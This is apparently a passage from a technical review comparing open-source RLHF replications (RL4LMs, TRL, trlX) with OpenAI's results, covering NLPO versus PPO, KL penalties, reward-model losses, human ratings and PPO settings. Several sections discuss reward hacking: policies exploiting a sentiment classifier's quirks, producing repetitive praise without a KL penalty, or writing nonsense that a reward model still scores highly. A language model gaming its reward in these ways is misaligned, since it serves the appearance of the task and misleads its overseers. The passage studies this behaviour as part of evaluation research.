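The masking policy's first two tokens have a total probability of 0.70, and the third raises it to 0.92, so the list stops there. The current policy gives those three tokens a total probability of 0.86, and dividing each of its three probabilities by 0.86 gives the last column.

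If the classifier had a quirk that gave high scores to "purple", ordinary PPO would sample the word in about one continuation in eleven and, because the reward was high, make it more likely. NLPO can't sample the word, so the policy can't learn to exploit the quirk from this prompt.

The PPO objective itself stays the same. If "great" earns a positive advantage, the objective improves until its probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.60, where the clip at 1.2 takes effect. In the paper's pseudocode, this ratio uses the policy's ordinary probabilities, not the rescaled ones. (The pseudocode is loose about sampling and could also mean that the older copy writes the text.)

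The mask only delays the policy's use of bad tokens. All prompts share the same network weights, so training on other prompts can make "purple" more likely here. In the example, its probability has already risen from 0.03 to 0.09. If the masking policy is refreshed now, "great", "good" and "dull" add up to only 0.86, which is below $p$, so the mask permits "purple" too. Ramamurthy and colleagues see this dependence on a recent policy as an advantage, because a recent policy has learned more about the task than the frozen reference model has. With $p = 1$, the mask permits every token and NLPO becomes PPO.

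### Movie reviews with and without the KL penalty

The RL4LMs version of the IMDB task is harder than TRL's. The policy reads up to 64 tokens of a review, which may be negative, and has to continue it with 48 tokens that sound positive. A DistilBERT sentiment classifier supplies the reward. The supervised model trains only on positive reviews.

Besides sentiment, the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when GPT-2 finds the text more predictable, and diversity. One of their diversity measures, distinct-2, is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of such sequences. These are averages over five training runs on the validation set:

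| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained GPT-2) | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.294 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 | 0.312 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 |
| NLPO | 0.611 | 33.8 | 0.286 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.626 | 35.0 | 0.307 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 0.620 | 34.8 | 0.310 |
| PPO, no KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 |
| NLPO, no KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 | 0.201 |

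Without the KL penalty, sentiment rises sharply and the text gets worse. PPO's distinct-2 is almost a third lower than in the run that kept the penalty, as happens when a policy repeats the same compliments everywhere. One sample reads "Great Movie! I highly recommend these movies! I highly recommend these movies!" NLPO's mask does not prevent this collapse, so it can't replace the penalty.

With the penalty, PPO scores 0.063 higher than supervised training on sentiment. Part of PPO's advantage on perplexity comes from the measurement, because the researchers compute perplexity with GPT-2 and the penalty keeps the policy close to GPT-2. Higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean worse writing, since the supervised model learned from real reviews and still has a higher perplexity than the untrained model.

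The gains are modest, perhaps because the runs were short. The researchers trained for 64,000 steps of one token each, which is about 1,300 continuations of 48 tokens. TRL's run used 25,600 samples, and OpenAI's used two million.

### Which settings changed the IMDB results?

Ramamurthy and colleagues preferred a discount $\gamma$ of 0.95 to OpenAI's 1. Over 48 tokens, the first then receives

$$0.95^{47} \approx 0.09$$

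or about 9% of the final reward. In their test, changing $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 1 raised PPO's sentiment score from 0.605 to 0.651 but its perplexity from 33.5 to 41.0. NLPO's perplexity rose from 32.7 to 43.7, while its sentiment fell slightly. A $\gamma$ of 0.5 was too low, and sentiment hardly improved on the untrained model. The authors conclude that discounting helps at least some of the time. It's a direct challenge to one of OpenAI's settings, but it comes from one small model and a short run. The paper is also inconsistent about the default, which is 0.95 in the text and 0.99 in the list of settings. At 0.99, the first token would receive about 62% of the final reward.

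They also varied how much data went into the reward. With a classifier trained on 2,000 labeled reviews, PPO reached 0.598, while supervised training on 10,000 positive reviews reached only 0.539. With no training data for the classifier, PPO stayed at 0.492, almost the same as the untrained model. This control shows that PPO's improvement came from the information in the reward, not from the extra training. The result supports spending a small budget on labels before demonstrations, at least for sentiment, where labeling a review is much faster than writing one.

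Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, often made the training loss diverge. When the policy sampled text differently during training and at test time, high training rewards did not carry over to the test, especially in translation.

### News summaries

The summarization experiments use articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with highlights written by the news authors as references. They do not use the Reddit TL;DR posts from OpenAI's 2020 paper. T5-base reads up to 512 tokens of an article, and the reward is ROUGE-1 (overlap in single words), an average of several ROUGE scores, or METEOR. The following test scores include SummaC, an automatic check of whether the article supports the summary:

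| System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | – | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.993 |
| Pretrained T5 | – | 0.372 | 0.256 | 0.654 |
| Supervised | – | 0.411 | 0.309 | 0.654 |
| PPO | ROUGE-1 | 0.410 | 0.276 | 0.622 |
| PPO | METEOR | 0.408 | 0.301 | 0.527 |
| NLPO | METEOR | 0.405 | 0.292 | 0.578 |
| Supervised, then PPO | METEOR | 0.426 | 0.316 | 0.726 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | METEOR | 0.429 | 0.319 | 0.743 |

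PPO alone roughly matches supervised training on ROUGE-1 while using far less data. Its 512,000 training steps produce 5,000 to 10,000 summaries at the permitted lengths, whereas OpenAI's 2020 runs used a million. Adding PPO or NLPO after supervised training improves every score in the table.

The RL4LMs paper describes the policies trained with reinforcement learning as factually consistent, but this holds only for the ones that began with supervised training. PPO without supervised training, using METEOR as the reward, scored 0.527 on SummaC, well below the untrained T5. Copying can also produce a high SummaC score, since an article's first three sentences score 0.993. One NLPO summary in the paper opens with the article's first clause word for word, much like the output of OpenAI's 2019 copying policy. Counting copied sentences, as OpenAI's paper did, would help show how much of the gain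 comes from copying.

### What did human raters think?

Ramamurthy and colleagues hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid at least $15 an hour. After a trial on IMDB outputs, 56 workers qualified. The study covered five of the seven tasks. Three people rated each text for fluency or coherence and for how well it did the job, with 100 texts per system for IMDB and 50 for news summaries. OpenAI's labelers had compared outputs side by side, whereas these raters scored texts separately. These are the average ratings:

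| System | IMDB coherence | IMDB sentiment | News coherence | News quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.60 | 3.10 | 3.73 | 3.69 |
| Supervised | 3.51 | 3.43 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| PPO | 3.46 | 3.58 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| NLPO | 3.49 | 3.61 | 4.03 | 3.83 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 3.45 | 3.64 | 4.21 | 3.97 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 3.48 | 3.73 | 4.30 | 3.98 |
| Human-written | 4.13 | 3.01 | 3.89 | 3.77 |

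The raters confirmed that removing the KL penalty damaged the text. On IMDB, PPO's average sentiment rating rose to 4.36 without the penalty, but its average coherence rating fell to 3.16. Both differences were statistically significant.

RL's advantage over supervised training is much less clear. On IMDB, PPO scored only 0.15 higher on sentiment, and the paper's significance test gives a p-value of 0.591, so chance could easily explain the difference. For news, supervised training followed by PPO or NLPO got almost the same quality ratings as supervised training alone, even though its ROUGE and METEOR scores were better.

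The news ratings in particular are open to doubt. Raters did not have to read the whole article and had to stay on the page for only 15 seconds. They rated the human-written highlights lower than the supervised model's summaries. Agreement between raters was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.28, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A real improvement might not have shown up in these ratings.

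### Is NLPO better than PPO?

The authors say that NLPO generally outperforms PPO, especially after supervised training. On IMDB, the size of its lead depends on which of their tables one reads. The scores above put NLPO ahead by 0.009, which is smaller than the variation between runs. Another table has NLPO at 0.637 and PPO at 0.605, a more convincing gap. The higher NLPO score comes from the best settings in a search over $p$ and $\mu$:

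| Setting | Sentiment score |
|---|---|
| $p$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 (with $\mu$ = 20) | 0.579, 0.588, 0.588, 0.619, 0.637 |
| $\mu$ = 1, 10, 20, 50 (with $p$ = 0.9) | 0.594, 0.622, 0.637, 0.603 |

NLPO performs worse with a strict mask, and also when it refreshes the mask after every update or only after every 50 updates. With poorly chosen settings, it performs worse than PPO.

For news summaries, NLPO's lead over PPO after supervised training is 0.003 on ROUGE-1. For each reward, the researchers tried six configurations of NLPO and two of PPO and took the best of each, so NLPO had more chances to get a lucky run. On ToTTo, the model trained with supervised learning and then NLPO scored higher on PARENT, a metric for factual accuracy, than every model on the public leaderboard, including models more than ten times its size. But raters scored it almost exactly the same as the supervised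 model.

The human evidence for NLPO has a statistical problem. After supervised training, NLPO leads PPO by 0.087 in the coherence of news summaries, with a reported p-value of 0.009. In the same table, the gap between NLPO and PPO without supervised training is slightly larger, at 0.093, but its p-value is 0.900. Under Tukey's test, which was used here, a larger gap should never get a larger p-value if every system has the same number of ratings. The same problem appears in the CommonGen table, where a gap of 0.113 has a p-value of 0.008 and a gap of 0.140 has a p-value of 0.601. Unless some pairs come from a separate test, some of these p-values must be wrong, and the human evidence for NLPO after supervised training depends on them.

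Without supervised training, raters clearly preferred PPO to NLPO on two tasks. On CommonGen, PPO scored 2.84 for coherence and NLPO scored 2.00, which was below the untrained model's 2.15. On ToTTo, PPO scored 2.75 and NLPO 2.25. The paper gives a plausible explanation, which is that NLPO's mask removes the wrong tokens if the policy starts out poor at the task.

These scores all come from the team that designed NLPO. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024), a paper on rewriting text to expose classifiers' mistakes, has an appendix entitled "Natural Language Policy Optimization vs PPO". The appendix repeats the argument for masking but has no scores for the two algorithms, so it isn't an independent test.

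### Does any of this replicate OpenAI?

The RL4LMs results match those of Ziegler and colleagues most clearly on the KL penalty. RL4LMs reproduces their finding with a different dataset and codebase, and adds human ratings and repeated runs. This is good evidence that the finding was not specific to OpenAI's code.

RL4LMs gives weaker support to OpenAI's claim that reinforcement learning improves on supervised training. Automatic scores usually improve when PPO follows supervised training, the order OpenAI used in its 2020 pipeline. But OpenAI's claim was about human preference, and the RL4LMs raters saw little or no improvement on news summaries.

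In RL4LMs, ROUGE rose while human ratings barely moved, whereas in OpenAI's 2020 work, ROUGE fell and human ratings rose. The results are compatible because each policy improved at what its reward measured. They suggest that the choice of reward matters more than the choice between PPO and NLPO, whose scores are usually close.

RL4LMs has no result that can be compared directly with OpenAI's win rates, because an average rating of 3.97 can't be converted into a win rate and none of the seven tasks uses Reddit posts. Ramamurthy and colleagues say they couldn't compare their work with InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, because its data was not public. But OpenAI's summary comparisons from 2020 were public, so a closer test of the summarization result was possible.

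## How close did the TL;DR summarization runs come to OpenAI's results?

TRL and trlX both have examples that use OpenAI's public comparisons of Reddit summaries. TRL's example stops after training a reward model. CarperAI used trlX to train policies as well, and later asked people to judge the summaries.

### TRL's reward model

Hugging Face's *Summarization Example* describes a script that trains a reward model on the comparisons. With a small GPT-2, Hugging Face got "slightly over 60% validation accuracy" and said this was aligned with OpenAI's results. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the labeler's preferred summary higher, so random guessing would get 50%.

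OpenAI's 1.3B reward model had an accuracy of 65.8% and its 6.7B model 70.8%, which is a gain of about 2.1 points each time the model doubles in size. The small GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and would have to double about 3.4 times to reach 1.3 billion. If the trend holds that far down, its accuracy should be about

$$65.8 - 3.4 \times 2.1 \approx 58.7\%$$

Slightly over 60% fits this trend, so Hugging Face's claim is fair. But the claim is easy to satisfy, because the trend comes from only two models, each with an error of about two points, and almost any working reward model of this size would score between 55% and 65%.

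Accuracy also depends heavily on which pairs the reward model judges. OpenAI's two figures come from pairs written by one SFT model, but OpenAI's validation data mixes summaries from many models. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang et al.) reports its 1B reward model's accuracy on each batch of that data. It was 50.8% on one batch, about the same as random guessing, and 77.1% on another.

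Hugging Face could have made a closer comparison by reporting an accuracy for GPT-2 XL. Its instructions include a command for training that model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and is nearly the same size as OpenAI's smaller reward model. The commands also start from plain GPT-2, whereas OpenAI started from a model that had already learned to summarize. In a comment in the instructions, Hugging Face recommends starting from such a model to follow the paper closely.

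The page for TRL's example lists the reward script and a configuration file for larger models but no PPO stage, so the example produced no summaries to compare with OpenAI's.

### How trlX fits a large policy into memory

trlX grew out of TRL. In the README of CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the developers thank von Werra for the library that "initially inspired this repo". They wanted to train much larger models than TRL's small GPT-2, spread over many GPUs.

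Memory is the main obstacle at this scale. PPO needs the policy, the reference model and the reward model at the same time, and training the policy also requires memory for gradients and optimizer state. The reward model from CarperAI's summarization example, *openai_summarize_tldr_rm_checkpoint*, takes up 11.8 GB by itself.

trlX saves memory by letting the policy and the reference model share most of their layers, in a design known as Hydra. The summarization example uses GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. CarperAI froze the bottom 20 layers and trained only the top eight. When trlX needs the probabilities of a summary under both models, it can do the following:

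1. Run the text through the 20 frozen layers once.
2. Send the result through the eight layers that PPO is training, which gives the policy's probabilities.
3. Send the same result through an untouched copy of those eight layers, which gives the reference model's probabilities.
4. Calculate the KL penalty from the difference.

Two separate models would need 56 layers in memory, while the shared version needs 36. Sharing also saves computation, because the text passes through the bottom layers only once.

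The method works because the bottom layers stay frozen during training, so they remain identical to the reference model's. This means PPO can only change how the top layers use what the bottom layers compute. OpenAI's paper mentions no such restriction, so the experiments would differ even with identical data and reward.

### The GPT-J example

CarperAI first described the run in *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, published by Weights & Biases in late December 2022. The team uploaded the SFT model, *openai_summarize_tldr_sft*, on January 2, 2023, and Weights & Biases published a longer tutorial about a week later. The tutorial's stated goal is to "recreate the results" of OpenAI's 2020 paper.

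The data came from OpenAI's release:

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with reference summaries | 116,722 | 6,447 | 6,553 |
| Comparisons of two summaries | 92,858 | 83,797 | – |

The training and validation posts total 123,169, the same number OpenAI gives for its filtered dataset, so CarperAI used the same posts.

The comparisons are harder to match to OpenAI's paper, which reports 64,832 in total, because the training split alone has 92,858. The extra pairs may come from OpenAI's evaluations, which it also released, but the batches have little documentation. A reward model trained on the whole split therefore learns from more human judgments than the paper reports, and some of them may be of a different kind.

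CarperAI chose as its SFT model the version of GPT-J with the best average ROUGE score on the validation posts. Its reward model started from the SFT model, as OpenAI's did, and outputs a number for each token. Before training, the code discards any pair in which the two summaries are identical or either has fewer than five words. It measures accuracy on only the first 10,000 pairs of its test split. Accuracy varies enough between batches that a different 10,000 pairs could produce a noticeably different figure.

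### The reward loss averages over tokens

OpenAI's reward model gives one score to each finished summary, and its loss depends on the gap between two such scores. CarperAI's code calculates the loss differently. It lines up the two texts, finds the first token at which they differ and takes the gap in scores at every position from there to the end of the longer summary. The loss for the pair is the average over these positions:

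$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_t(x,y_w) - r_t(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r_t$ is the score at position $t$ and $n$ is the number of positions. A comment in the code describes something else, which is training only on the last value before the padding (the filler tokens that bring all texts to the same length). The score that the code returns for a summary does come from a single position at the end.

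Suppose two summaries differ over three tokens, and the preferred one leads by 0.1, 0.5 and 1.2:

| Position | Gap in scores | Loss at this position |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Last | 1.2 | 0.26 |

The reward model's averaged loss is about 0.46, but its loss would be 0.26 if it were based on the last token alone. CarperAI's loss curve is therefore not comparable with one from a reward model that uses only the final score.

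Averaging also changes what the reward model learns. In this example, the loss pushes about twice as hard to widen the gap at the first position as at the last, because the first gap is small. But the first word or two may not show which summary will turn out better. Part of the training then goes into predicting from the opening how a summary will end, even though PPO never uses the early scores.

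The averaged loss could still be useful. Each comparison provides a training signal at many positions instead of one, and learning to predict a summary's quality halfway through may also help the model score the finished summary. Neither write-up compares the losses, so they don't show whether averaging made the final scores better or worse.

When the summaries have different lengths, the code also compares the last words of the longer one with the padding after the shorter one. If the preferred summary is the shorter one, even its final score comes from a padding position. This is less harmful than it sounds, because the model has read the complete summary by then, but it makes the final score come sometimes from a word and sometimes from padding. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by training and scoring only at the end-of-text token.

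### Every summary competes with the Reddit author's

Before passing a score to PPO, trlX's example subtracts the score of the reference summary for the same post:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$$

The December report places this formula next to OpenAI's sentence about shifting the scores until the reference summaries average zero, but the two operations differ. OpenAI subtracted the same number from every score, while CarperAI subtracted a different number for each post, so every reference summary scores exactly zero.

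The difference is easiest to see with two posts, one of which gets high scores whatever the policy writes:

| | Policy's two summaries | Reference | With one shared offset | With trlX's subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 3.0 and 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 and 2.2 | −0.2 and 0.2 |
| Post B | −1.0 and −0.6 | −0.8 | −2.2 and −1.8 | −0.2 and 0.2 |

The shared offset is 1.2, the average of the two reference scores. It leaves post A's summaries four points ahead of post B's, although the policy did equally well on both. The value head has to learn that posts like A bring high rewards, and until it does, PPO will credit the policy for getting an easy post. trlX's subtraction removes that difference from the start. This fits the reason given in Weights & Biases' tutorial, that the raw scores vary a lot.

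The subtraction shifts the scores of all summaries of a post by the same amount, so the best policy for a given KL penalty stays the same. But it can increase or reduce the noise in training. If post B's reference summary had been excellent and scored 1.0, the policy's summaries would get −2.0 and −1.6, even though they are no worse than before. The subtraction helps when scores vary more because of differences between posts than because of differences in the quality of their reference summaries.

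It also makes trlX's reward easier to interpret. A reward of 0 means a labeler should be equally likely to pick the policy's summary or the reference, and a reward of 0.2 means a 55% chance of picking the policy's. A mean reward above zero is therefore a rough prediction that labelers would usually prefer the policy's summaries to the Reddit authors' own. It is rough because PPO trains the policy to raise this reward.

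### Reward up, ROUGE down

The mean reward rose during PPO, but the resulting policy had lower ROUGE scores than the SFT model on the test posts. According to the tutorial, CarperAI's result matches the trend in OpenAI's, where the scores also fell.

This is correct, but a fall in ROUGE is weak evidence of success. ROUGE falls when a policy learns to summarize posts better than the people who wrote them did, but it also falls when a policy exploits the reward model and writes nonsense. The reward would rise in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them either.

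OpenAI could separate them because people had read the summaries. CarperAI's early write-ups have no human evaluation. The tutorial shows samples from both models and leaves readers to decide which are better. The page for CarperAI's released policy, *openai_summarize_tldr_ppo*, has no model description or results.

The December report also mentions a problem with how CarperAI chose its final model. The team used the validation posts as prompts for PPO, then picked the version with the highest mean reward on those same posts. Because the policy had already trained on them, the score doesn't measure how well it would do on new posts. The test posts were still available to measure that.

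Choosing by reward is a more serious weakness. If a policy gets worse while its reward keeps rising, as OpenAI's did under weak KL penalties, this rule will select the late, worse version. It would be safer to have people read samples from a few versions with different amounts of drift.

Unlike OpenAI, however, CarperAI published the training code for all three stages, along with a 6B SFT model, reward model and policy, so anyone with a large enough GPU could generate summaries and judge them.

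### The 2023 paper adds human judges

CarperAI published its human evaluation in December 2023, in the library's conference paper, *trlX*. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) repeated the summarization task with policies of 440 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 20 billion parameters. They describe all four as part of Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, but the largest is probably GPT-NeoX-20B, an older EleutherAI model that they use elsewhere in the paper.

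The team trained all the PPO policies with its best reward model. The paper gives this model's size as both 6B and 6.9B, but identifies it as GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The reward model was therefore more than ten times the size of a 440M policy. Using a large reward model is a sensible way to improve small policies, since larger reward models predict human choices better.

The training set contains 92,534 comparisons and the validation set contains 83,629, slightly fewer than in the GPT-J tutorial. Filtering out identical and very short summaries would explain the difference.

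The researchers also trained models with ILQL, which learns from existing text. Each comparison became two examples, with a reward of +1 for the summary the labeler chose and −1 for the other. These models started from the pretrained model because starting from the SFT model brought little benefit. Under this scheme, ILQL needs no reward model and doesn't generate text during training, which is the slowest part of PPO. According to the paper, generation can take up to ten times as long as the forward and backward passes for an update.

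The researchers found that plain +1 and −1 labels worked better than scores from the reward model, even though the scores distinguish a narrow preference from a clear one. They saw the same thing in their dialogue experiments, where they suggest that the reward model sometimes scores the rejected text above the chosen one, which adds errors that the human choices don't have.

For the evaluation, annotators read posts from the test set and chose between two summaries. One came from the SFT model and the other from a PPO or ILQL model of the same size. At 6B and 20B, annotators preferred PPO's summaries more than 70% of the time. ILQL did slightly worse than PPO. (In the text, the authors describe both methods as having "greater than 10% win-rates" at most sizes. Read literally, that could be a crushing defeat, so they presumably mean a lead of more than ten points.)

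The human evaluation is the strongest evidence that trlX's summarization pipeline worked, because a policy that had only learned to exploit the reward model would be unlikely to win 70% of comparisons judged by people. It also addresses the doubt left by the GPT-J write-ups, since people preferred the policy's summaries even though their ROUGE scores were slightly lower.

ILQL's summaries were shorter than those of both PPO and the SFT model, but annotators often preferred them because they covered the key points better. Length accounted for part of OpenAI's own win rate, but it can't explain ILQL's wins over the SFT model. It might explain some of PPO's wins, and Havrilla and colleagues report no correction for it.

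The human evaluation is hard to judge because the paper doesn't state how many posts or annotators it used, or how often the annotators agreed. With 100 comparisons, a 70% win rate would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, compared with about three points for 1,000 comparisons. The appendix includes instructions for annotators, but they are for the dialogue experiment, where annotators had to choose the more helpful answer from an assistant.

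The paper refers readers to its appendix for the ROUGE scores of the 6.9B SFT and PPO models, but the published appendix doesn't include them. It contains training settings, benchmark scores for the dialogue models, the annotator instructions and experiments with synthetic comparisons. The only support for the claim that PPO scored slightly lower, as in OpenAI's work, is one sentence in the paper.

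### Beating a different opponent

Havrilla and colleagues write that their models' win rates are "comparable to the original works" and that this validates their implementation. Their chart of win rates includes OpenAI's 6B result, and the bars look similar, but they use different baselines. The trlX win rates are against SFT models, whereas OpenAI asked people to compare each model's summaries with the human-written ones.

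A simple model of pairwise choices shows how much this matters. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a strength $s$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

This is the same assumption that underlies the reward model's loss. It implies that the odds of winning multiply along a chain of opponents:

$$\text{odds}(\text{policy over reference}) = \text{odds}(\text{policy over SFT}) \times \text{odds}(\text{SFT over reference})$$

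A 70% win rate over the SFT model means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. The missing piece is how often trlX's SFT models would beat the reference summaries. In OpenAI's experiments, a supervised model about twice the size of the 6.7B policy won 43% of the time, which means odds of 0.75. If trlX's SFT model were equally good, its policy's odds against the references would be

$$2.33 \times 0.75 \approx 1.76$$

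or a win rate of about 64%. The result changes a lot with the quality of the SFT model:

| SFT model's win rate over references | Policy's win rate over references, if it beats SFT 70% of the time |
|---|---|
| 30% | 50% |
| 43% | 64% |
| 50% | 70% |

If the SFT model is weak, a policy that beats it 70% of the time would only tie with the Reddit authors. For that policy to match OpenAI's 70% win rate against the human writers, its SFT model would already have to be as good as those writers. None of the supervised results OpenAI reported in figures reached that level.

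Run in the other direction, the Bradley–Terry calculation gives OpenAI's 6.7B policy an expected win rate of about 76% against the supervised model that won 43% of the time. trlX's "greater than 70%" could be close to that or a few points short. This is the fairer comparison, and it's reasonably encouraging for trlX. But the supervised models differed in size, and the two groups of judges worked under different instructions. Real preferences also needn't follow the Bradley–Terry model. For example, annotators might reward length when both summaries are competent but ignore it when one is plainly wrong.

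The researchers compared each policy with an SFT model of the same size to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they wanted to know whether it helps models of every size. A small policy could improve greatly and still lose to the human-written reference summaries, so a comparison with those alone would hide the improvement.

But it would have been easy to have the annotators also judge the dataset's reference summaries alongside the SFT summaries, because the GPT-J example already retrieves the references to calculate its rewards. The result would have been directly comparable with OpenAI's chart.

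### Who reproduced OpenAI's summarization result first?

Two papers make claims that seem to conflict. Havrilla and colleagues say trlX includes "the first known open-source replications of several well known RLHF models". Three months later, in March 2024, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* claimed to be the first to openly reproduce the scaling behavior (how results improve as models grow) in OpenAI's Reddit work.

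trlX has a good case for being first with an open pipeline. CarperAI was uploading checkpoints about fourteen months before the *N+* paper. Of the other two libraries, TRL had stopped at a reward model, and RL4LMs didn't use the Reddit posts at all. If a replication means running the same stages on the same data and finding that people prefer the result to supervised training, trlX had one by the end of 2023.

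The trlX experiments were not set up to show how summary quality changes with model size. Each policy was compared with an SFT model of its own size, so the baseline improved along with the policy. If a 1.4B policy and a 20B policy both won 70% of the time, that wouldn't show whether the larger one writes better summaries. The reward model also stayed the same size throughout, and the missing ROUGE table was going to cover only one size.

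Huang and colleagues trained an SFT model, a reward model and a PPO policy at each of three sizes, with four random seeds. They could then check each stage separately:

| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy on OpenAI's validation pairs | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |

The SFT models' ROUGE scores also rose with size, as did the policies' win rates over the reference summaries. The best 6.9B policy won nearly 80% of the time. This time policies of every size were compared with the same reference summaries OpenAI used, so the trend does show that the judge prefers larger models' summaries.

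However, the judge was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, rather than trained labelers. The 80% doesn't show an improvement on OpenAI's 70%, because GPT-3.5 may rate summaries by different criteria from the people OpenAI hired. The trend across model sizes is safer to rely on than a single figure, since a judge with a constant bias can still rank models correctly. But the ranking would also mislead if larger models were better at producing whatever GPT-3.5 is biased toward.

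The two claims are therefore compatible. trlX had people compare its policies' summaries with those of SFT models, while the *N+* researchers had a language model compare theirs with the reference summaries written by Reddit users. OpenAI obtained its 61% and 70% by having people compare its policies' summaries with the reference summaries, which neither team did.

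## Which of OpenAI's PPO settings did the libraries keep or change?

TRL took most of its PPO settings from OpenAI's 2019 work. trlX kept many of the same numbers but trained fewer layers and rescaled its rewards. RL4LMs adapted PPO from a general-purpose library with different conventions. These settings control how quickly the policy changes and how far it can drift, so two libraries can run PPO on the same task and produce quite different policies.

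The table below uses one documented configuration per project. The values for OpenAI's 2019 style tasks come from the paper by Ziegler and colleagues and the description of the released code in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. The 2020 column relies only on *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, since OpenAI didn't release the training code for that work. TRL's settings are from the movie-review notebook that Hugging Face published for version 0.1.1. The trlX column covers the summarization runs in the 2023 paper by Havrilla and colleagues. Most RL4LMs values come from the news-summary example in AllenAI's README for version 0.2.1, but the discount, dropout and value network settings come from the RL4LMs paper. "Unknown" marks settings missing from these sources.

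| Setting | OpenAI 2019 | OpenAI 2020 | TRL 0.1.1 | trlX 2023 | RL4LMs 0.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (1.3B), 7 × 10⁻⁶ (6.7B) | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 512 (1.3B), 256 (6.7B) | 256 | 256 | 64 tokens |
| Passes over each batch (PPO epochs) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Discount γ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 or 0.99 |
| Advantage parameter λ | Unknown | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Unknown |
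| Policy clip | 0.2 | Unknown | 0.2 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Value clip | On, size unknown | Unknown | 0.2 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Value-loss weight | Unknown | Unknown | 0.1 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Initial KL coefficient | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.005 or 0.01 | 0.001 |
| KL target | 6 | None mentioned | 6 | 6 (appendix only) | 0.2 |
| KL horizon | 10,000 | None mentioned | 10,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
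| Reward normalization | Mean 0 and spread 1, then whitening | References average 0 | None listed | Division by a running spread | None listed |
| Advantage normalization | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Sampling temperature in training | 0.7 | Unknown | Not set | Unknown | Not set |
| Limit on candidate tokens | None | Unknown | None | Unknown | 50 most likely |
| Dropout | Off | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Off recommended |
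| Trainable layers | No freezing mentioned | No freezing mentioned | No freezing mentioned | 8, or all but 8 | No freezing mentioned |
| Value network | Shared with policy | Separate | Shared with policy | Shares frozen layers | Separate |

trlX's sentiment example is missing from the table because the 2023 paper gives few of its settings. For a sentiment benchmark, Havrilla and colleagues report a batch size of 32 and a varying number of frozen layers.

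### Did TRL copy OpenAI's learning rate?

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network's weights. TRL uses 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, the same rate that Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks. Hugging Face almost certainly copied it, since it says in the notebook that the parameters are "mostly taken from the original paper". To three digits, the rate equals √2 × 10⁻⁵. OpenAI's summarization rate, 7.07 × 10⁻⁶, is half of that, so both look like points on a search grid.

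OpenAI's main style runs used a 774M model, about six times the size of TRL's. Smaller models can often be trained with higher learning rates, and in 2020 OpenAI used a higher rate for its 1.3B policy than for its 6.7B policy. Judging by model size alone, TRL's rate is probably lower than necessary. But the paper gives only one rate for style tasks, so OpenAI may have used it for its own 124M runs too.

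The batch size points the other way. TRL uses 256 responses per batch instead of 1,024, so its estimate of the best direction to move is noisier, which is usually a reason to take smaller steps. In both OpenAI papers, the learning rate roughly halves when the batch size does:

| OpenAI run | Batch size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, style | 1,024 | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2019, summarization | 512 | 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ |
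| 2020, 1.3B | 512 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2020, 6.7B | 256 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |

The task or the model size also changed each time, so this isn't evidence of a rule. But TRL kept the same learning rate while changing two of the things it depends on. OpenAI's code also lowers the learning rate to zero over the run, and TRL's notebook lists no such schedule.

trlX's 5 × 10⁻⁶ is close to OpenAI's 2020 rate for the 6.7B policy. Havrilla and colleagues say they used one set of values for all runs unless they note otherwise. Their 1.4B summarization policy would then have learned at a third of the rate that OpenAI used for its 1.3B policy.

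RL4LMs has the lowest learning rate, but its batches are also of a different kind. In the README's example, ten copies of the environment each generate 512 tokens per round, and PPO makes five passes over these 5,120 tokens in batches of 64. That comes to

$$5 \times \frac{5{,}120}{64} = 400$$

updates per round. OpenAI's 2019 runs made four updates per batch, and each used 1,024 continuations of 24 tokens, or 24,576 tokens. An RL4LMs update therefore sees about 1/400 as much text. With so many noisy updates, a small learning rate is a sensible choice.

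### Paper or code?

The notebook credits OpenAI's paper, but several of TRL's PPO values aren't in it. Ziegler and colleagues report the learning rate, the four passes and the discount, but they left the other parameters at the defaults of PPO2, an earlier OpenAI implementation, without listing them.

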